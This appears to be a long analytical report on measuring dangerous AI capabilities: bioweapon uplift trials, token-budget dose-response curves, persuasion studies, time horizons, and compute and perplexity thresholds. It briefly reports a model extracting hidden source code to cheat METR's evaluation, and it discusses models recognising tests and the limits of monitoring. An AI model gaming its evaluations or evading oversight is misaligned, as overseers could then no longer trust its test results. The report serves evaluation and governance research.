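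Anthropic has supplied most of the published ratios since. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The model group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, although OpenAI and Meta had run earlier ones.

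Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.5, a statistically significant increase. In a later trial on reconstructing a virus, Vaccaro and colleagues give ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, so newer models seem to help more. But these are ratios of marks on a grading scheme, and a plan with twice the marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

Small groups also make the ratios unstable. Anthropic's report on Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for acquisition plans, but when the company included that model in the Opus 4 trial, the ratio was 1.5 and no longer statistically significant. With nine people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. At that threshold, the average person with the model would outscore about nine in ten of those without it.

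Newer results have the same problem. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology protocol, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been a worse assistant than its predecessor, so differences of one error may be noise. None of the participants produced a complete protocol.

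Outsiders can check little of this. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that many of the published descriptions gave too little detail to interpret. In the Opus 4 trial, for example, Anthropic set the level of significant additional risk at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 percent, so a model would have needed 125 percent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, and if the maximum was 100 percent, no model could reach that level.

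Ho and Berg accept that developers have to keep some details secret, because a full grading scheme could help an attacker. But disclosing the range of the scores and how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's ability would not help anyone build a weapon. They also suggest that tests by outside bodies deserve more trust, because a company has a motive to test too little.

### The dispute over physical bottlenecks

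Ho and Berg also object that the published tests barely cover the physical work. Sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons stress two obstacles. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily put into words. The other is infrastructure, because a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. A trial that ends with a written plan tests neither obstacle. Active Site's trial tested tacit knowledge but not infrastructure, because it supplied the laboratory.

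Ho and Berg themselves doubt that these obstacles are decisive. They say that expert virologists don't rate manual skill far above the other difficulties, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. They agreed with Anthropic's 2025 decision to add safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that calling all of these skills tacit knowledge makes the easy ones look as hard as the difficult ones, and that the simplest routes to harm may not need expert judgement. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the 7,500 students who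 enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems.

Students in a competition usually have teachers, so they are an imperfect guide to how a novice would do working in secret. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it supports part of the argument. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Very few completed the whole core sequence, though, so something else was stopping them.

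In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They examined the DNA task, in which people had to settle on a design at the computer before doing any laboratory work. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have held the others back.

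The notebooks showed that many people had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a design that could have worked in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent that the original count implies. The true figure for the whole group may be lower, because people who chose a good design may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, about half of those who requested materials were bound to fail however well they worked, and the models had frequently given them wrong advice.

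Developers can correct bad advice by improving the model, but they can't give a user practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift.

But current models are still unreliable at related work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments that assemble and copy DNA, found that the best system tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27 percent of its protocol-writing tasks. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. An expert could pick out the good attempt, but a novice might not know which to follow. Most of the failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught. Because Active Site had simplified its DNA task, 2026 models may well have mastered it without being reliable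 on harder ones.

The sceptics are probably right that getting a laboratory and materials remains a serious obstacle, since no trial has shown that a model helps people overcome it. Their argument about manual skill is now weaker, because at least part of the Active Site result, which looked like its best support, came from errors that newer models make less often.

### Making uplift a standard measure

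Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to become as routine as benchmark scores. They propose that every trial test three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the result for people with the model divided by the result for people alone. Comparing the model's result alone with the result for people using it shows whether the people contributed anything. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with a model scored about half of what recent models scored alone, so a trial without the model-alone condition would have underestimated what a more trusting user could achieve. In a wet laboratory, the model can be tested alone only if robots do the handling.

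If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone in the model group does, the ratio of their success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made an impossible task possible, which is the clearest case of type-dependent risk. But a single success is weak evidence for that conclusion, because if the model had no effect and only one person in the trial succeeded, that person would be in the model group about half the time.

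They also want safety trials to reverse the usual statistical priorities, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial should have at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. Detecting a rise from 5 to 25 percent would require about 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of Active Site's trial. When a trial finds no significant difference, they ask for an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a limit set in advance. The Active Site trial would count as reassuring under a fivefold limit but not under a twofold one, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62.

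The right limit depends on how much uplift in the laboratory increases danger outside it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An increase smaller than fivefold makes sense if a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that stop people, but the estimate is an opinion that nobody can check against experience.

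Time is a bigger practical obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks did, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside the faster tests that developers repeat for every model. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might add capacity for these trials. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

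Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift between trials from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running a new trial when the predicted uplift exceeds a set level. There is little data to fit the formula to so far. Their survey of the published trials contains only nine ratios, from different tasks and mostly from one company.

The twice-yearly schedule also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do this within days. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models the trial would have to come before the release.

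## Measuring how risk grows with the amount of use

An uplift trial can show that a model helps people, but with only two conditions it cannot show what happens when they use the model ten times as much. For a harm that grows with use, an evaluator also needs to test levels of use between those two conditions, as toxicologists have long done with doses.

### The dose-response curve

The dose is the amount of a substance that an animal receives, and the response is the animal's reaction. Very low doses may have no visible effect. The threshold dose is the smallest dose with a detectable effect, and it is unrelated to the capability thresholds that companies set. Above the threshold dose, the response increases and usually levels off at a maximum.

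Many of these curves fit the Hill equation, which the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced in 1910 to describe how oxygen binds to haemoglobin:

E = Emax × D^n ÷ (D50^n + D^n)

E is the response, measured from its level at zero dose, Emax is the largest possible response, and D is the dose. D50 is the dose that gives half the maximum response. The exponent n, called the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness of the curve. With n = 1, the dose has to rise 81-fold to take the response from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum. With n = 4, a threefold rise is enough, so someone who has tested only low doses gets little warning. Every dose above zero produces some response, so the equation has no true threshold, but when n is large the curve is so flat at low doses that it appears to have one.

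A toxicologist may also record what fraction of the animals react at all. That fraction rises gradually with the dose because some animals tolerate more than others. Many AI tests are similar, with tasks in place of animals. The model either solves a task or doesn't, and some tasks need far more effort than others.

The curve is a loose analogy for AI in several places. A milligram is the same amount in every laboratory, but a newer model or a better scaffold can get more done with a million tokens. A model can also use early tokens to learn something that makes later ones more productive. Many AI curves are still rising where the testing stops, so nobody knows their maximum or the dose that gives half of it. Unlike toxicologists, who usually observe harm directly, AI evaluators usually observe a test score.

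### Tokens and attempts

The simplest dose is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
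| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |

The last column gives the equivalent of D50. The formula assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, but a novice choosing among laboratory protocols might not be able to.

Evaluators also vary how long a single attempt may last, because real agents don't only repeat the same attempt. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and reply.

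In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A run at the full limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

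To show why this matters for thresholds, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and perhaps 30 percent with 50 million. A straight line through those two points rises about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. On that line, reaching 60 percent would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt, or about $475 at AISI's average cost. The line must eventually flatten, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. A log-linear result is probably the middle part of an S-shaped curve whose upper end lies beyond the tested budgets.

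The rise is gradual because some tasks need a larger budget than others. Under the repeated-attempts formula, raising the chance of success on a single hard task from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times as many attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that each larger budget brings more tasks within reach, so the same rise across a whole set of tasks takes a much larger increase in budget. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer also take an agent more tokens, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

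A flat curve also needs interpreting, because curves can flatten for different reasons. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers call a curve flat if it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. By that definition, all ten models they tested on 71 short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models had both levelled off before 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, was completing most of the steps and had little left to gain.

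Outside cyber, extra tokens sometimes barely improve performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so the steep cyber curves are probably realistic in this respect. They are a poor guide to biology, though, because feedback there is slower.

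These curves also cannot fall, because AISI's researchers count a run as a success from the moment it first succeeds, whatever the model does afterwards. When they scored only the final submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, because models sometimes abandoned a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a fall of this kind in two small open-weight models, whose accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. For dangerous tasks, the first success is often the right thing to count, since an attacker can stop once he gets what he wants.

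An actor with a fixed budget must also choose between one long run and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one batch has ten times as many independent attempts as another, it will contain the best attempt ten times out of eleven, so independent attempts gain exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Long agent runs kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined, and they lost their advantage over starting afresh. A test that allows only one very long run can therefore underestimate what an actor could achieve with the same budget.

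### Exposure to persuasion

The dose is less obvious for persuasion. It could be the number of conversations, their length, or the amount of information in them. The response is usually how much people's stated opinions change.

According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments published in 2025 that persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts a model's replies were, and much less on the model's size or on tailoring messages to the individual. Other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring, so its importance remains unsettled. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that the most persuasive models and prompts in the 2025 experiments also made less accurate claims. In the paper's own experiment, the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier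 work, and about 96 percent of them passed the accuracy check. This result comes from one model at one time, but it suggests that a developer can now make a model give more information without making it less truthful.

The sequel, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, June 2026), reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems competed against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, do research in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

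The researchers then slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Coached experts tied with this version. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. The result fits a dose-response relationship, since the advantage disappeared when the AI's speed and message length were limited. But the capped and uncapped systems give only two points on the curve, and the coaching may explain part of the tie.

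The effect of a campaign also depends on how many people it reaches, which such experiments cannot measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation has a 2 percent chance of changing a vote. A campaign with 100,000 conversations would change about 2,000 votes, and one with 200,000 would change about 4,000, as long as every conversation reaches a new person. A tenth conversation with the same voter would probably achieve less than the first. Although the number of changed votes may grow smoothly, the result of the election changes only when that number is large enough to overcome the margin.

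### Queries in deployment

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. Suppose 900 test queries produce no harmful answer. The rule of dividing 3 by the number of test queries puts the upper limit on the true rate at a third of 1 percent, which would still allow 300 harmful answers in 90,000 queries. Narrowing that range by counting failures would require a much larger test.

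In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) learned more from a small sample by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it with the behaviour in question. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million will pass any ordinary test. Its probability is still informative, because a larger set of queries is likely to contain a few with higher probabilities, and those few account for most of the danger in a large deployment.

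They found that the logarithm of the largest elicitation probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. If p is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then:

−log p = c × n^(−a)

The constants c and a come from fitting the equation to the small sample. For example, the worst 1 percent of queries might each have a chance of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1 percent at least one in 100,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of that threshold falls from 6 to 5, which is five-sixths of its earlier value. If it falls to five-sixths again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the threshold is about one in 15,000 for the worst 0.01 percent and about one in 3,000 for the worst 0.001 percent. An evaluator can make this forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries after testing 1,000.

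When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for a common, minor harm, because a company can plan differently for about 100 incidents than for about 10,000. It is much less useful when a single incident would be a disaster. If the forecast is 0.3 incidents, the company could have to expect three, or the true figure could be 0.03 and the event unlikely. About one forecast in seven misses by even more. The extrapolation also assumes that real queries resemble the test set, but a determined attacker will look for the phrasing that works best.

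### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known curve in AI evaluation, uses nearly the same mathematics but varies the difficulty of tasks rather than the amount of use. It measures how success falls as tasks get harder, with difficulty measured by the time a human expert needs. It appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At the time, the model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had been doubling roughly every seven months.

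METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so one can write it as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^n)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon and n is the steepness. This is a decreasing form of the Hill equation, with h in place of D50. If h is two hours and n is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 11 percent of 16-hour ones. The horizon is therefore not the limit of what the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also corrects the common misreading that the horizon is how long the model can work unattended. When models complete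 a task, they usually finish much faster than people do.

The 50 percent is an average over tasks, so using it in the repeated-attempts formula can overstate the chance of success. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But if GPT-5 cannot do the tasks it always failed, ten attempts at each task would solve only about two-thirds of all the tasks.

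METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the midpoint of a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest models no longer fail often enough. AISI has the same problem with its short cyber tasks, and it keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon.

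AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases frontier models' 80 percent time horizon on these tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60 percent steeper for models released over the past year. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without the budget used to measure it.

A model's attempts to cheat can also change the figure. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. It detected them more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same way. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

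METR published an update in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer and others that call for judgement. Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

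Figures from real work show the same weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours, far below METR's figures for models released months earlier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in messy real ones.

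Naam is right about the level, but the rate of growth is less clear. OpenAI's figures for March were 23 and 13 percent, which would put the 50 percent point at just under an hour. That roughly implies that the 50 percent point doubled in about five months, not much slower than the usual four months in METR's recent trend. Naam relies on the 80 percent point, which he finds grew far more slowly than forecasts implied. Both growth rates can be right, because October's curve is flatter than March's, and on a flatter curve the 80 percent point lies further below the 50 percent point. The 50 percent point matters more for an attacker who can easily retry, while an employer who needs dependable work would look at the 80 percent point.

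### What the slope leaves out

Dose-response tests are most useful for comparing models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* held the budget at 10 million tokens and found that the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the budget was the same, the gain came from the models and how they handled the task. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no particular skill needed from the operator. An evaluator can use both results to judge whether to worry more about attackers with more money or about newer models.

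The slope of a curve is only as relevant to risk as the outcome being measured. If scores on written virology questions are a poor proxy for laboratory work, a curve of those scores is no better, even if it rises smoothly with the token budget. Adding more points to the curve cannot show whether the task lies on a path to severe harm.

Extrapolation is the other weak point. The table compares three curves that an evaluator could hardly tell apart at the doses tested. The figures are invented, and both Hill curves have n = 1.

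| Dose | Straight line | Hill curve, maximum 100%, D50 = 100 | Hill curve, maximum 20%, D50 = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 (tested) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 (tested) | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 100 (not tested) | 100% | 50% | 17% |

With ordinary measurement error, all three would fit the data, yet at a dose of 100 they predict anything from a modest effect to certain success. None of them includes a sudden jump, such as when a budget becomes large enough for a model to get past a bottleneck. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, and is trying to define the smallest budget beyond which more spending no longer extends what a model can do. If a curve is still rising at its last point, the score there is a lower bound, and an attacker with more money may do better.

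## Training compute and perplexity as substitutes for task tests

Every curve in the previous section depends on someone choosing the right tasks. A general measure of a model's size or quality would avoid that choice and might give warning of abilities that nobody thought to test. Lawmakers in Europe and California already use one such measure, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

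### Compute thresholds in law

Developers count training computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB-53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report before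 release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Under both laws, the compute threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, and does not ban models that exceed it. In Europe, those duties include testing. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this use of compute as an initial filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Compute suits that role because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The threshold also exempts small firms that cannot afford such a large training run.

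Both figures date from an earlier generation of models. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered the leading models of the time. California's figure matches one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked. No known model had reached that figure when the order was issued. The order set a much lower figure, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently thought that the danger from a given amount of computation varied by field.

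A fixed amount of computation also produces a more capable model every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given quality of text prediction had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model just above California's threshold with a tenth of the computation about 27 months later, and the law would not apply. Halving times from five to 14 months also fit their data, which puts the delay between 17 and 47 months. Both laws allow their thresholds to be revised, but a regulator who wants to lower one needs evidence from task tests that models trained with less computation have become dangerous.

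Reasoning also weakens the thresholds, because both laws count the computation used to train and fine-tune a model but not the computation it uses when working on a problem. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget lengthened models' time horizons, but it would not change the figure counted under either law. Training compute can also rank models in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which is older and generally weaker.

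### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity avoids one of these faults. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument in response to OpenAI's proposal. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development, but thought it was much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

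To measure perplexity, a tester takes text that the developer kept out of the training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

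In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as built in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict a very large body of data. Techniques such as prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then draw out what the model can do. Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from pretraining, and that perplexity measures progress in it.

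He also published figures that companies normally keep secret, from OpenAI's main test set, which consists of code from the company's own systems. The table's two middle columns are calculated from the first, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The values for mathematics at 0.76 and for the range still to come are from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

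| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
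| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% | Further abilities expected, of unknown kind |

Between the first ChatGPT and models that can produce new mathematics, the typical probability of the right token rose by about ten percentage points. Nobody could have predicted from that rise what the models would be able to do. Pachocki makes the same point and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next.

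He proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and stop at each one until they have met a specific milestone in understanding and overseeing their models. One example would be a new method to replace today's chain-of-thought monitoring. He wants an industry standard that sets the first limit and the milestone for passing it, and later a framework for successive limits. This is far stricter than the compute laws, because a developer at the limit would have to stop until it reached the milestone.

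Pachocki sees the matter as urgent because AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. He also expects current methods of checking models' intentions to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. According to Free Press Journal, the perplexity of OpenAI's models already improved much faster in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment and only partly to automation.

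On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, and at the first threshold the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want developers to use it alongside other evaluations. They also argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and cite the competitive disadvantage OpenAI faced from its own pause in September.

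Neither document sets a first limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the second document also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Warning of abilities that nobody has tested

The best argument for a general measure such as training compute or perplexity is that new abilities often appear unexpectedly, while task tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. If a model's perplexity is well below that of any earlier model, evaluators have a reason to look for new abilities before they know what those might be. A limit on either measure would also give them time to look.

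Pachocki adds that perplexity can stay useful longer than particular tests. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and the older models would score almost nothing on most current benchmarks. Perplexity on a fixed set of held-out text can rank all three models on one scale. He also expects the measure to remain useful however much of the research AI takes over, because it measures the resulting model, not how it was made.

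Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks Anthropic and Google to do so. He would at first accept figures that cannot be compared between companies, because the change from one model to the next within a company is already informative. He notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, and criticises the company for not naming a specific alternative.

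### Do abilities appear suddenly?

How much a general measure can add to task tests depends partly on an older dispute over whether abilities grow gradually or appear suddenly. Evaluators can follow gradual growth with ordinary tests and forecast what comes next, but task tests may not reveal a sudden ability until it is too late.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted this improvement.

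Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. An arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, just as an attack works only if every step does, so steady gains per digit produce a sharp rise in correct answers. When they counted wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

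Their argument explains many of the jumps, but the jumps can still be dangerous. An attacker gains nothing from a nearly complete attack, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right measure when risk depends on the kind of task. The smoother score is useful as a warning because it shows partial progress, which is also why AISI records milestones.

Later work suggests that some jumps are more than a product of scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared them at equal training loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks they did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring. The result supports Pachocki's choice of measure, although the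 models were small by current standards and were trained on the same data, unlike models from competing developers.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict such jumps. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and they could sometimes use the pattern to forecast how a model with up to four times the training compute would perform. But the method works only for tasks someone has already named, so it doesn't help with the unknown abilities that worry Pachocki.

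OpenAI's figures fit the idea of loss thresholds but cannot confirm it. The company matched abilities to values only after the abilities had appeared, and it did not publish success rates on a fixed set of tasks for those values. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. The mathematics example has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, because an open problem counts only as solved or unsolved, which hides partial progress. Pachocki describes answers arriving one after another once OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76, but earlier models may have been getting steadily closer. The figures are therefore better evidence that surprises will continue than that the next ones will come at 0.7.

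### No particular task

Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself lists. One is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. An evaluator cannot tell from a value of 0.75 whether a novice could complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help, or whether the model could take over a defended network.

The average can also hide a single important mistake. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token program and gives the right token a probability of 99.9 percent at every point except one, where it gives 1 percent. Its log-perplexity on the correct program is about 0.006, which is extremely good, but its own program will almost certainly contain an error, which may stop the program from working.

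A model can even have lower perplexity than a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that when a new model is more confident than an old one, perplexity favours it only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. In an invented example, one model answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly but always claims 99 percent confidence, while another answers 85 percent correctly and always claims 85 percent confidence. Their log-perplexities are 0.47 and 0.42, so perplexity ranks the less accurate model higher. This happens because perplexity heavily penalises overconfidence, which is often sensible but is not the same as measuring ability.

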